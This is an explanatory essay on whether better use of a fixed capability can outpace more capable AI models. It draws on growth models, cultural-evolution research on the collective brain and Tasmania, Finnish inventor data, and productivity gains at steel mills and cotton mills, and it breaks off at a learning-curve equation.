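# Innovation versus raw intelligence: can better use of a fixed capability outpace better AI models?

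## What counts as capability and what counts as its application

Technology advances when the minds and machines behind it become more capable, or when people get more out of the ones they already have. *Underlying capability* is what a mind, a machine or an artificial-intelligence (AI) system can do before anyone improves how it is used. In a thinking agent, people commonly call this "raw intelligence". *Application* is everything that gets more out of a given capability: tools, methods, organisation, accumulated knowledge and skill. Most advances combine the two, and forecasts of AI differ widely depending on which one the forecaster considers the main source of progress.

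Human history is the longest record of progress through better use of existing capability. People 20,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, or larger, yet they had few tools and virtually no economic growth. According to figures the philosopher Magnus Vinding uses, output per person worldwide was only about 50 percent higher in 1500 than in 20,000 BC. By 1950 it was more than ten times its 1500 level.

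Anthropologists disagree about whether human brains have shrunk. In *Human brains have shrunk*, DeSilva and colleagues (2023) put the average brain volume for 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls from before the end of the last Ice Age at 1,458 cubic centimetres, and the loss since then at 100 to 150. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) had criticised an earlier version of the team's dataset in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*. Of its 987 specimens, 578 were from the last hundred years and only 23 were from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, the period critical to the team's hypothesis. When Villmoare and Grabowski grouped the modern human skulls by century and averaged each group, they found that brain size had been stable for 300,000 years. DeSilva's team replied that this method gives one unusual skull from a thinly sampled century the same weight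 as hundreds from a well-sampled one. The dispute matters little for the present puzzle because neither side finds that brains have grown.

Brain size is a crude measure of ability. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people of Europe and the Near East. They found that the combination of gene variants that today predicts higher scores on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations over ten thousand years. They found no trend in the variants that predict brain volume. They warn that the predictor comes from industrialised societies and that nobody knows which trait natural selection was favouring in preliterate ones. The finding weakens any claim that human minds have not changed since the Ice Age, but it does little to explain modern technology, because most of the rise happened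 more than 2,000 years ago, long before economic growth took off.

IQ scores can also change much faster than genes. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* describes the Flynn effect, a rise in US scores of about three points a decade for roughly a century. That adds up to about 30 points, or two standard deviations. Vinding distinguishes cognitive talents, such as the capacity to learn mathematics, from cognitive abilities, such as having learned it in a culture able to teach it. An IQ score reflects some of both, so the line between capability and application is blurry even in people.

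Researchers in cultural evolution explain much of what humans have achieved by a "collective brain", a population whose members learn from one another. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* argues that innovation no more needs a particular innovator than a thought needs a particular neuron. AI might advance in a similar way. If developers stopped producing more capable models, engineers and users could still build better tools around the existing ones, organise many copies of them and store what those copies find out. How far AI could advance this way depends partly on how one defines intelligence and partly on what exactly has stopped improving.

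### Two definitions of intelligence and two models of progress

Vinding distinguishes two meanings of "intelligence". The first is individual cognitive abilities, the kind IQ tests aim to measure. The second is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Cognitive abilities clearly help people achieve goals, but they aren't enough on their own to put up a large building or send a spacecraft to the Moon. People disagree about how much of the ability to achieve goals comes from individual cognition.

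It is easy to switch from one definition to the other without noticing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of danger from advanced AI, has defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which sounds like the ability to achieve goals. Yet, as one reader of Vinding's argument pointed out, Yudkowsky's scenarios start with a superintelligent program that has little influence on the world. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, a program with almost no influence cannot be superintelligent. The scenarios make sense only if superior cognition comes first and leads to power, which is the claim in dispute.

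Using these definitions, Vinding builds two simple models of economic and technological growth, which mark the ends of a spectrum. In the *single-bottleneck* model (Model 1), individual cognitive ability is by far the main driver of growth and by far the main constraint on it. In the *many-bottleneck* model (Model 2), it is one important constraint among several, alongside scientific instruments, energy, mining and manufacturing equipment. The tools that exist at any time largely determine which tools people can build next, so people have been using technology to improve technology for centuries, gradually and across all kinds of tools.

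To illustrate the many-bottleneck model, Vinding imagines removing combustion engines or telecommunications from the world of 1950, and argues that growth would turn negative until people reinvented them. This shows that tools are indispensable, but not how much growth an extra unit of tools would add compared with an extra unit of intelligence, since removing human minds would also stop growth.

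The two models' predictions diverge when machines surpass people. On the single-bottleneck model, human minds stop being the limit once AI systems exceed humans at enough cognitive abilities. The AI systems then improve themselves, and the economy doubles in months or weeks. On the many-bottleneck model, progress continues roughly along existing trend lines, because the other constraints remain and limit progress more as cognition becomes plentiful. The overtaking itself takes perhaps months or weeks on the first model, but many decades or even centuries on the second.

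Vinding places I. J. Good, the statistician who introduced the idea of an "intelligence explosion", near the single-bottleneck end, along with Yudkowsky, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the rationality teacher Anna Salamon. He puts the technologist Ramez Naam near the many-bottleneck end, along with the futurist Max More, the forecaster Theodore Modis, the writer Tim Tyler, the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher François Chollet. He favours the many-bottleneck model.

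The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky at length on these questions, and the engineer Eric Drexler do not fit either model. Both doubt that a single self-improving system will set off an explosion. They expect capability to spread across a whole economy of AI systems, which resembles the many-bottleneck model. But they also think it quite likely that growth will become explosively fast, which is the central prediction of the other model.

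### What an AI model is, and what surrounds it

A current AI *model* is a large network of simple processing units, loosely inspired by nerve cells. Numbers called *weights* set the strengths of the connections between the units. In *training*, the network processes examples, and an algorithm measures the error on each and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than a hundred experts, describes how developers do this in stages. In *pre-training*, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a *base model*. They then refine it in *post-training*, for instance by *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely and penalised ones less likely.

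*Inference* is the use of the finished model. When someone asks for a travel plan, for example, the network computes a reply without changing its weights. The computation this takes is called *inference compute*, and users can apply more or less of it to the same question.

Developers rarely offer a model on its own. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A *scaffold*, also called a harness or wrapper, is software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, and runs it in a loop so that it can carry out a task over many steps. A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions. A benchmark score always depends on both the model and how it is run. It can also mislead about practical use. The *International AI Safety Report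 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems do well in controlled tests but less well in real conditions.

The same survey finds that, since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation during use, rather than from larger models alone. Whether these gains count as progress by application depends on what one holds fixed.

### Three meanings of a fixed capability

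In the strictest sense, "fixed capability" means *fixed weights*, so any improvement has to come from instructions, tools, the scaffold or more inference compute.

A looser meaning is a *fixed base model*, where developers don't repeat the expensive pre-training but may train the resulting model further. The further training can be cheap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who further trained highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated with a leading model. But the gain then comes partly from the stronger model that supplied the examples, so a fixed base model does not guarantee that all the capability was already in it.

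The loosest meaning of "fixed capability" is *fixed hardware*. The chips stay the same, and developers may do anything with them, including training an entirely new model by a better method. Computation is then the scarce resource, and chip time used for longer answers is unavailable for training.

Step-by-step reasoning shows how much depends on what counts as capability and what counts as its application. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives as an example a riddle about something that is dark in the morning and that someone grinds and then drowns. A system without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and gave reasons for that answer, although sugar is white. A reasoning system first generated a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, in which it compared a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, and correctly chose the coffee bean.

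Developers usually obtain this behaviour by further training. *Logic-RL* (2025) rewarded a model for correct answers and penalised it for errors. The trained model began to recheck its steps, try several solutions and backtrack, and the paper reports that such hesitation was absent after pre-training. The result is a better model on the strictest meaning, because the weights changed, but on the looser meaning it is a better application of what pre-training had produced, because the base model was the same.

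Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, reached similar performance without further training. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and their method "sharpens" these probabilities, making likely answers even likelier. For example, if one complete solution is twice as probable as another, squaring both probabilities makes it four times as probable. Computing this exactly for every possible answer is impossible in practice, so their algorithm repeatedly redraws parts of an answer and uses the model's own probabilities to keep or reject each new version. On tests of mathematics, programming and science, the unchanged base models nearly matched models trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes beat them. That gain counts as application under all three meanings.

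| Change | If the weights are fixed | If the base model is fixed | If the hardware is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new scaffold or sampling method | application | application | application |
| Reinforcement learning that produces step-by-step reasoning | better model | application | application |
| A new base model, trained by a better method on the same chips | better model | better model | application |
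| A larger base model, trained on more chips | better model | better model | more hardware |

Karan and Du's result suggests that reinforcement learning mostly draws out reasoning that the base model could already produce, but researchers have not settled the point. According to the subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning adds "a few decisions the base model would not make", which would be a small but real addition. Critics have also challenged the sampling method. The title of one critique includes the phrase "more correct mass, worse answers", meaning that the method can put more probability on correct solutions and still give worse results.

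Human history fits the second meaning better than the first. Each child starts with roughly the same kind of brain, then spends years learning, which physically changes the brain's connections. A model with fixed weights doesn't change this way, and it loses whatever it works out in one session unless the scaffold stores it in a file or database. So human history is good evidence that a stable starting point plus a lot of further learning can go very far, but weaker evidence about a model with fixed weights.

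### A higher level and a faster rate

An improvement in application can raise performance once, or it can change how fast performance grows. Suppose output in year $t$ is $A(1+g)^t$, where $A$ is the starting level and $g$ is the yearly growth rate. A one-time improvement multiplies $A$ by $k$ and leaves $g$ unchanged, which is equivalent to $\ln k / \ln(1+g)$ years of ordinary progress. In an economy that grows by 3 percent a year, a one-time gain of 34 percent puts output ten years ahead of where it would have been. Raising the growth rate from 3 to 4 percent takes about 31 years to produce the same lead, but the lead keeps widening after that.

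A good new scaffold for a frozen model seems to be a one-time gain. To keep up with successive models whose performance doubles every year, the people working on application would have to find another doubling every year. A long enough series of one-time gains looks just like growth, and much of human technology has probably advanced that way. But some gains can happen only once, such as reaching the speed of light in communication, an example Vinding gives, drawing on the economist Robert Gordon.

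Vinding's two models of progress disagree mainly about the growth rate. An economy that doubled every two months would grow by 6,300 percent a year, whereas under the many-bottleneck model growth stays close to familiar rates. As evidence for the many-bottleneck model, Vinding points out that world economic growth fell from above 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent in the 2010s, although computers were by then far better than people at arithmetic and memory storage and did an increasing share of technical work. Slower population growth accounts for a good part of that fall, and a defender of the single-bottleneck model can answer that arithmetic was never the ability that mattered. Vinding calls each of these observations weak evidence on its own. Even growth of 3 percent a year would compound so much that, after two centuries, a single year's increase would be more than eleven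 times the size of today's world economy.

One critic of Vinding accepts nearly all of the many-bottleneck model but still expects explosive growth, because more output pays for more AI systems, which produce more ideas, which raise output again. Vinding replies that this loop would need an explosion in the production of chips and energy, and that growth in both has been slowing. If the critic is right, though, the growth rate could rise without any individual model improving, as long as factories kept making chips to run more copies.

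## How knowledge builds up while brains stay the same

A human society can become more capable by adding people, or by connecting them better, without anyone's brain improving. *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) explains this through copying. People imitate whatever seems to work, often without knowing why, and each generation passes on a somewhat larger stock of techniques. The stock is now so large that nobody could recreate it in a lifetime.

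Capable people without this inherited knowledge can fare very badly. Muthukrishna and Henrich point to explorers who died in new environments because they lacked local know-how. Robert Burke and William Wills, for example, crossed Australia from south to north and then died of malnutrition in 1861 at Cooper Creek, where the Yandruwandha people lived. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha fed him. Burke and Wills had weeks to learn what Yandruwandha children learned over years, so their deaths suggest that intelligence does not quickly replace inherited knowledge, but we can infer little from them about how a more intelligent party would have fared.

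### Where new ideas come from

Even if people mostly copy, new techniques still have to come from somewhere. Muthukrishna and Henrich name three main sources: serendipity, recombination and incremental improvement.

Serendipity is luck that somebody recognises. Charles Goodyear accidentally touched rubber to a hot stove and noticed that it toughened instead of melting. He saw the value because he already knew, from the Roxbury India Rubber Company, what was wrong with ordinary rubber. Mistakes in copying also occasionally produce something that works better than the original.

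Recombination, the meeting of previously separate ideas, would explain why several people so often make the same discovery at about the same time. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus's essays and Robert Chambers's *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation* and travelling widely among islands. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Carl Scheele, Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier all have a claim to discovering oxygen. Historians have collected hundreds of such cases.

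Incremental improvement means tinkering with what exists. For example, at least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan made the versions that sold.

Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge that these are examples, and that nobody has analysed a random sample of inventions to see how much each source contributes. Simultaneous discovery is probably the strongest evidence, because it implies that without Darwin, someone else would soon have proposed the theory of natural selection. But this doesn't show that ability was unimportant. Newton and Leibniz were both exceptional mathematicians, and calculus may have needed someone with that rare ability, even if it didn't need either of them in particular.

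The speed of innovation also depends on three other things. The first is *sociality*, how many people each person can learn from. Larger cities, for instance, produce more patents per inhabitant. The second is *transmission fidelity*, how accurately people copy. Teaching, writing and printing all improve it, and so does earlier learning. Knowing discrete mathematics, for example, makes programming easier to learn. The third is *cultural variance*, how much people differ in what they believe and do. Most changes to an established method make it worse, but if learners prefer to copy successful people, the few improvements spread and the failures die out.

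More contact between people can reduce variance, because everyone ends up copying the same solution. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* describes an experiment in which Derex and Boyd asked groups to find the most effective combination of ingredients for a virtual remedy. According to that review, partially connected groups kept a wider range of solutions and were better at finding effective new combinations than fully connected groups. Muthukrishna and Henrich think real societies are still so loosely connected that more contact would help them.

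### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, had earlier expressed the same three factors in one equation. Imagine a population in which every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Copying is difficult, so most learners end up worse than the person they copied. A few end up better, through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment. In the next generation everyone copies the best of these new learners. The average skill then changes in each generation by

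$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Here $\Delta \bar{z}$ is the change in average skill, in arbitrary units, and $N$ is the number of learners who share knowledge. The loss in copying, $\alpha$, is the gap between the expert's skill and the skill that learners most often reach. The spread, $\beta$, measures how much learners' results differ. The constant 0.577 comes from the Gumbel distribution, the curve Henrich uses for those results, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm.

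The formula compares a loss with a gain. If $N$ people draw results from this curve, the best result lies on average $\beta(0.577 + \ln N)$ above the most common one. When that distance is greater than $\alpha$, the best new learner surpasses the old expert and skill grows. When it is smaller, even the best learner falls short, and skill declines from one generation to the next. The number of learners needed to avoid decline is therefore

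$$N^* = e^{\,\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$$

Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and compare a fairly simple skill, with $\alpha = 7$, and a harder one, with $\alpha = 8$:

| Skill | Learners needed to avoid decline | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler ($\alpha = 7$) | about 616 | +1.87 | +0.26 |
| Harder ($\alpha = 8$) | about 1,670 | +0.87 | −0.74 |

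If the population shrinks from 4,000 learners to 800, people keep improving the simpler skill but gradually lose the harder one, even though nobody has become less intelligent.

The model can also be used to roughly compare the effects of having more learners and having better ones. Henrich treats $\alpha$ as depending on both the skill's difficulty and the way human minds work, so better learners would presumably have a lower $\alpha$. With $\beta = 1$, lowering $\alpha$ from 8 to 7 helps as much as multiplying the number of learners by 2.7. Doubling the number of learners adds only 0.69 to the change per generation, whether it grows from 1,000 to 2,000 or from 1 million to 2 million. So extra learners always help in this model, but matching a steady improvement in the ability to learn takes ever more of them.

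If $\alpha$ stays constant, the equation implies that a large enough population improves forever. In practice, a skill becomes harder to copy as it becomes more elaborate, so $\alpha$ rises until improvement stops. A larger population would then settle at a higher level of skill. A single increase in population therefore gives a one-time gain, but continued growth can keep raising the level.

### Tasmania, the Pacific islands and the laboratory

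Henrich designed the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tool. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas covered the land bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and fishing nets.

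The archaeological record suggests that Tasmanians lost some of their technology, though they may never have had everything the mainlanders used. At the Rocky Cape site, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by three to one 7,000 years ago and by fifteen to one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared altogether about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones had disappeared from Tasmanian sites by 3,800 years ago, although one archaeologist suspects that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of seals. Stone tools became somewhat finer, as the model predicts for simpler skills.

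Henrich argues that a cold, maritime climate doesn't explain why the Tasmanians lacked complex tools, because people made such tools in Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, where it is even colder. They fished with nets and barbed spears, and made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process that used seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north.

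A single island can't settle the matter, since Tasmania differed from its neighbours in more than isolation. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific island populations around the time of early European contact. As the science writer Matt Ridley explains, they counted each tool's working parts as well as the number of tools. A stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. Larger populations had more kinds of tool and more complicated ones. Muthukrishna and Henrich add that islands with more contact also did better. Ten populations is a small sample, but Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that the variety and complexity of toolkits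 also increased with population size among 40 groups of farmers and herders.

Laboratory experiments can vary how many people each participant can copy while holding everything else constant. In a typical design, one "generation" of participants learns a task and the next learns from them. Muthukrishna and Henrich describe three independent sets of these experiments. On sufficiently complex tasks, skill built up over the generations when participants could learn from more people. They copied the most successful person and, where possible, also borrowed from the next best. In one experiment, the first generation were experts, as in a population that has just become isolated. Skill then fell faster, and to a lower level, among participants who had fewer people to learn from.

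*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports the opposite result for paper planes. Participants who could copy one earlier participant made planes that flew further over the generations, while those who could copy two or four made no progress. The larger groups had better planes to copy but didn't make good use of them. Paper planes are easy to improve by trial and error, so the task may be too simple for the theory to apply. Another possible reason, suggested by an exploratory analysis, is that several designs at once overwhelmed participants' working memory. If so, a larger population helps only as far as its members have the mental capacity to use what others know.

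### Does population size explain the archaeological record?

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues criticise both Henrich's model and the evidence for it. They object that people don't all copy the best person. Field studies suggest that children in small-scale societies learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where people learn only from their parents, or copy the most common behaviour, a larger population brings no advantage.

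Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the original paper had already dealt with learning from parents. If learners copy the best person a share $p$ of the time and their parents otherwise, the right side of the equation is multiplied by $p$. With $p = 0.1$, the 800 learners in the example above would lose the harder skill a tenth as fast, but they would still lose it. Population size stops mattering only if $p$ is exactly zero, and field evidence makes that unlikely. Aka foragers in central Africa first learn from their parents and later from great hunters and prestigious shamans. Vaesen himself had tested the model under weaker assumptions in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) and concluded that, with some qualifications, it largely held up. Henrich's side has the better argument here, though the algebra doesn't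 cover people who always follow the majority. For them, the reply relies on experiments in which people preferred to copy success when some options had clearly higher payoffs than others.

The critics are more persuasive on Tasmania. They argue that bone points are the only tool Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which are all harder to make. If isolation destroys the most difficult skills first, these should have disappeared before bone points. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich calls them crude rafts that women sometimes pulled along as they swam. Henrich and colleagues left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on it. That may be true, but the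 theory's best-known example is still in doubt.

The third dispute is about statistics. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as environmental risk. Two of them, Kline and Boyd's study and one of food-producing societies, found an effect of population size, and the other six found none. Henrich and colleagues object that the negative studies counted the people in each group, whereas $N$ is the number of people who share knowledge. A small band that often meets its neighbours belongs to a much larger pool of learners. Islands make a better test because the sea limits contact. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because unless researchers measure contact in advance, they can blame any negative result on contact they didn't see.

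In *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016), Vaesen and colleagues narrowed their claim. They wrote that they had meant to deny only that population size explains the patterns archaeologists find, not that it matters in cultural evolution. The evidence fits this position fairly well. Experiments and island comparisons show that population size and contact can matter, but not that changes in population caused particular changes in prehistory.

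The main rival explanation is that people build more elaborate tools where a failed hunt is more dangerous. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) claims that all the data on hunter-gatherers' tools support this explanation. Vaesen and colleagues are more cautious, and also consider specialisation, which lets each person practise fewer skills for longer. None of these explanations requires one group to have better brains than another, so which one is right matters little to the question of raw intelligence.

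### How constant has human ability been?

Henrich assumes that people's evolved cognitive abilities are the same across the species. The record of brain size gives no reason to think these abilities improved, but the DNA study by Akbari and colleagues gives some, at least for Europe and the Near East. A rise in inherited ability would lower $\alpha$ and allow a population of the same size to master harder skills. Nobody has measured how much $\alpha$ falls when ability rises by a standard deviation, so we can't yet compare the sizes of the two influences. But natural selection takes many generations to produce a noticeable change, whereas people can learn a new technique in days. Henrich mentions that European practices spread rapidly among Tasmanians after contact.

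Rising IQ scores are a more awkward case because they coincided with a century of very fast technical progress. If the 30-point rise in the United States reflects a real gain in ability, capability was not constant in the period that matters most. Muthukrishna and Henrich attribute the rise to the collective brain itself. Along with tools, people inherit concepts and ways of thinking that make them better at solving problems. For example, the average American knows roughly ten times as many words as someone in a small-scale society.

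On this account, adults became more capable because of accumulated knowledge, not because they were born with better brains. More capable adults then add to the knowledge from which the next generation learns. This loop makes it impossible to divide twentieth-century progress neatly into a part due to ability and a part due to application. It leaves the narrower claim that human societies have advanced enormously without a comparable improvement in what children are born with.

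Muthukrishna and Henrich also give biology a role. Human brains are about three and a half times as large as chimpanzees'. In the two researchers' simulations, knowledge is more likely to start accumulating in a species whose members are already good at learning alone.

### Who becomes an inventor

Data from Finland show that individual intelligence helps predict who becomes an inventor, even if inventions come from the collective brain. In *The Social Origins of Inventors*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2017) combined official records of income and education with European patent applications and the IQ tests that Finnish conscripts take at around age 20. Their sample contained about 350,000 men born between 1961 and 1984, of whom 4,754, a little over 1 percent, were inventors. They measured ability with the visuospatial part of the test, which involves reasoning about shapes and patterns,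 because researchers consider it less dependent on upbringing than the verbal and arithmetic parts.

Men whose fathers were at the very top of the income distribution were about ten times as likely to become inventors as men whose fathers were at the bottom. But about two-thirds of the estimated effect of parental income disappeared once Aghion and colleagues accounted for the parents' education and social position and the son's IQ. The direct effect of a high IQ was almost five times as large as that of a high-income father, and was especially strong near the top of the IQ range. The IQ effect also held between brothers close in age, so differences between families can't fully explain it.

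*The social origins of inventors* (2017), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a study of who becomes an inventor. IQ accounted for 66 percent of the variation that the researchers' model captured, and parental education for 16 percent. For doctors and lawyers, parental education was the main factor.

These percentages are shares of what the model could explain, and a model can explain very little of why one person invents and another doesn't. They also depend on what else the model includes. In an earlier draft, *Living the American Dream in Finland* (2016), the same team attributed 81.7 percent of the explained variation to a man's own education and only 16.8 percent to his IQ. Men with higher IQ scores tend to study for longer, so part of the effect of IQ comes through education, and a model that counts education separately attributes less to IQ. Parents' education also matters.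 *2022 Klein Lecture Parental Education and Invention* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023), a later study of 1.45 million Finns, used the distance to the nearest university to separate the influence of parents' education from other advantages of educated families, and found that this influence was large.

Even with these qualifications, the Finnish data are evidence that raw intelligence matters. Among people with access to roughly the same knowledge, those with higher measured ability are much more likely to add to it. This is compatible with Henrich's model, in which progress depends on the rare learner who surpasses the expert. A learner can do that through luck, and presumably also through talent.

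The data are much less informative about how fast a whole society invents. They compare Finns with other Finns of the same period, so they can't show what would happen if everyone's ability rose. They also can't show how many of the inventions someone else would have made a little later. A Finn of equal talent in 1700 could not have invented most of what these men patented, because the components and the science did not exist.

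Aghion and colleagues also found that a high IQ raised a man's chance of becoming an inventor by more if his father was richer. Finland has free universities and low income inequality, yet some of its most able men apparently never became inventors because their families could not give them enough support. Such a country could get more inventions from the ability it already has.

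## How the same factory and the same computer come to produce more

A factory comes closer than a whole society to a controlled test of what better use can achieve, because its owners can leave the machines unchanged for years while people keep working with them. The best-known case is the Horndal steelworks in central Sweden. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the owners made minor repairs and replaced broken equipment but invested in nothing new for 15 years from the mid-1930s. Output per worker still rose by about 2 percent a year, or about 35 percent over the period.

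The Swedish economist Erik Lundberg reported the case in 1961, and economists now call this kind of growth the "Horndal effect". A year later Kenneth Arrow, in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, attributed it to the experience workers gain by doing a job. Hendel and Spiegel (2014), in *Small Steps for Workers, a Giant Leap for Productivity*, mention another explanation by Mats Genberg, who credited small alterations to the machines, changes in organisation and harder work. Of these, only the changes in organisation are purely a better use of what the factory already had. The alterations made the machines slightly better, and harder work is extra labour even if nobody stays longer. Experience and organisation therefore probably account for less than the full 2 percent a year.

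David (1973), in *The Horndal Effect in Lowell, 1834-1856*, found the same effect in a cotton mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, and also credited experience. William Lazonick and Thomas Brush later argued that better relations between managers and workers explained it. Bessen (2003), in *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers*, pointed to a change in who did the weaving. In 1842 the Lowell firms began assigning each weaver three looms instead of two. Until then most weavers had been literate farm girls from New England who stayed only a while. Afterwards the firms increasingly hired local residents, including illiterate and Irish workers. Literate weavers learned new technology faster, but local weavers stayed longer, so the firms had more time to benefit from what they learned on the job.

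Skill mattered so much because a weaver who spends less time on each loom can run more of them. If a loom needs attention half of the time, one weaver can run two looms. If a more skilled weaver has to attend to each loom only a third of the time, she can run three, and her output is 50 percent higher. If the firm also buys looms that weave 20 percent faster and need no more attention, the two gains multiply, and output per weaver rises by 80 percent in total. Bessen (2012), in *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?*, found that much of the growth in output per hour in nineteenth-century cotton weaving came from better workers, who spent less time monitoring the looms, rather than from inventions. As workers became more skilled, it also became worthwhile to give each of them more machines.

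Horndal and Lowell both show workers producing more per hour, which does not necessarily mean that each machine produced more. When one weaver tends three looms, each yard of cloth takes less labour, but each loom may weave only as much as before. To find out how far people can push a fixed machine, one has to measure the machine's own output.

### Nearly twice the steel from one furnace

Hendel and Spiegel studied a steel mill that melts scrap in an electric furnace and casts it into bars called billets, which the company makes into reinforcing rods for concrete. From 1997 to 2008 the mill kept the same furnace, ran day and night, and made one unchanging product, and few workers left. Average output still rose from 321 to 613 tons a day, or by about 5.7 percent a year.

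The mill works in batches called heats, each of which takes about an hour. Daily output is

$$y = U \times h \times q$$

where $U$ is the share of the time that the mill is running, $h$ is the number of heats in a full day of running, and $q$ is the number of tons per heat. All three rose:

| | 1997 | 2008 | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time running | 78.4% | 96.0% | 1.23 |
| Heats per full day | 17.3 | 23.7 | 1.37 |
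| Tons per heat | 23.6 | 26.9 | 1.14 |
| Tons per day | 321 | 613 | 1.91 |

None of the three improvements is spectacular, but together they nearly doubled the mill's output.

The mill ran more of the time because managers cut planned maintenance from one day a week to about eight hours every two weeks. They also gave workers more freedom to deal with unexpected problems. Under the previous owner, workers had tended to ask the chief executive what to do.

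Heats became faster partly because of a group bonus, which the company introduced in 2001. The bonus depended on tons produced per hour, and all three of the day's shifts shared it. By 2008 it had grown from about 35 to about 60 percent of base pay. Managers said it made people "run rather than walk", and that its main purpose was to get workers to drive out weak colleagues who held everyone back. After the company raised the bonus targets, however, the mill ran slightly less of the time, perhaps because hurried crews damaged more equipment.

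The weight of a heat depends on whichever part of the process has the least capacity: the furnace, the equipment that refines the molten steel, the casting machine or the supply of scrap. Whichever part was the bottleneck, workers could get more from the same equipment by finding better settings. A thicker heat-resistant lining lets the furnace complete more heats before it needs relining, but leaves less room for scrap. A longer electric arc melts scrap faster but wears out the lining. Loading more scrap produces more steel, but makes an electrode more likely to break and stop the melt. The best compromise differs from mill to mill even when the equipment is identical, so the crew had to find it by trial and error. One early trial of a better way to load scrap ended in an accident.

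To separate these influences, Hendel and Spiegel looked for jumps in output after the mill shut down for investment and after the bonus changed. The company invested about $25 million over the period, or about 3 percent of the value of the steel it made. Investment accounted for 15 percent of the growth in output and the bonus for 18 percent. Neither explained the remaining two-thirds, which amounted to about 4 percent a year. Measured by value added, which is the value of the steel minus the cost of materials and energy, the unexplained growth was about 3 percent a year. The managers credited constant small experiments. Hendel and Spiegel find this plausible because output rose gradually and the managers could describe many such changes, but the two had no direct evidence for it.

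Hendel and Spiegel attribute only sudden gains to investment. If a crew took a year to learn what a new transformer could do, most of the benefit would be counted as unexplained, although it required both the transformer and the crew. Something like this probably happened after the company replaced the refining furnace's transformer in 2005. Heats became heavier but slower, so daily output did not clearly change at first. Hendel and Spiegel suggest that small adjustments may be necessary before new equipment raises output, as they were on a much larger scale when factories switched from steam to electric motors. The unexplained two-thirds is therefore likely to include some delayed benefits of better equipment.

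The mill's output grew more slowly after years of tinkering, but it was still growing at the end of the twelve years. Daily output rose by about 2.7 tons each month until mid-2001 and by about 1.8 tons each month afterwards. Because output was also higher by then, the growth rate fell from roughly 10 percent a year to roughly 4. By 2008 the mill was running 96 percent of the time, so eliminating every remaining stoppage would have added only another 4 percent. But as that source of growth ran out, heats became heavier, and total output grew as steadily between 2004 and 2008 as in the years just before.

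Experts can badly underestimate how much more an existing facility can do. Bruce Tether and Stan Metcalfe, whose study Hendel and Spiegel summarise, found that Heathrow airport's runway capacity grew by 14 percent in the 1990s with no change to the runways, although experts had thought no increase was possible. At India's largest rail mill, output per shift rose by 28 percent between 2000 and 2003. Sanghamitra Das and colleagues attributed over half of that increase to training that helped employees avoid mistakes and breakdowns.

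These examples show that large gains are possible with fixed equipment, but not how common they are. Economists write about a neglected plant when its output rises unexpectedly and have little reason to write about one whose output stays the same, so the average factory may well gain much less.

### The learning curve

Engineers and economists often describe improvement through experience with a *learning curve*, in which the cost of a unit falls as the total number of units made so far increases:

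$$\text{cost} = a\,x^{-b}$$

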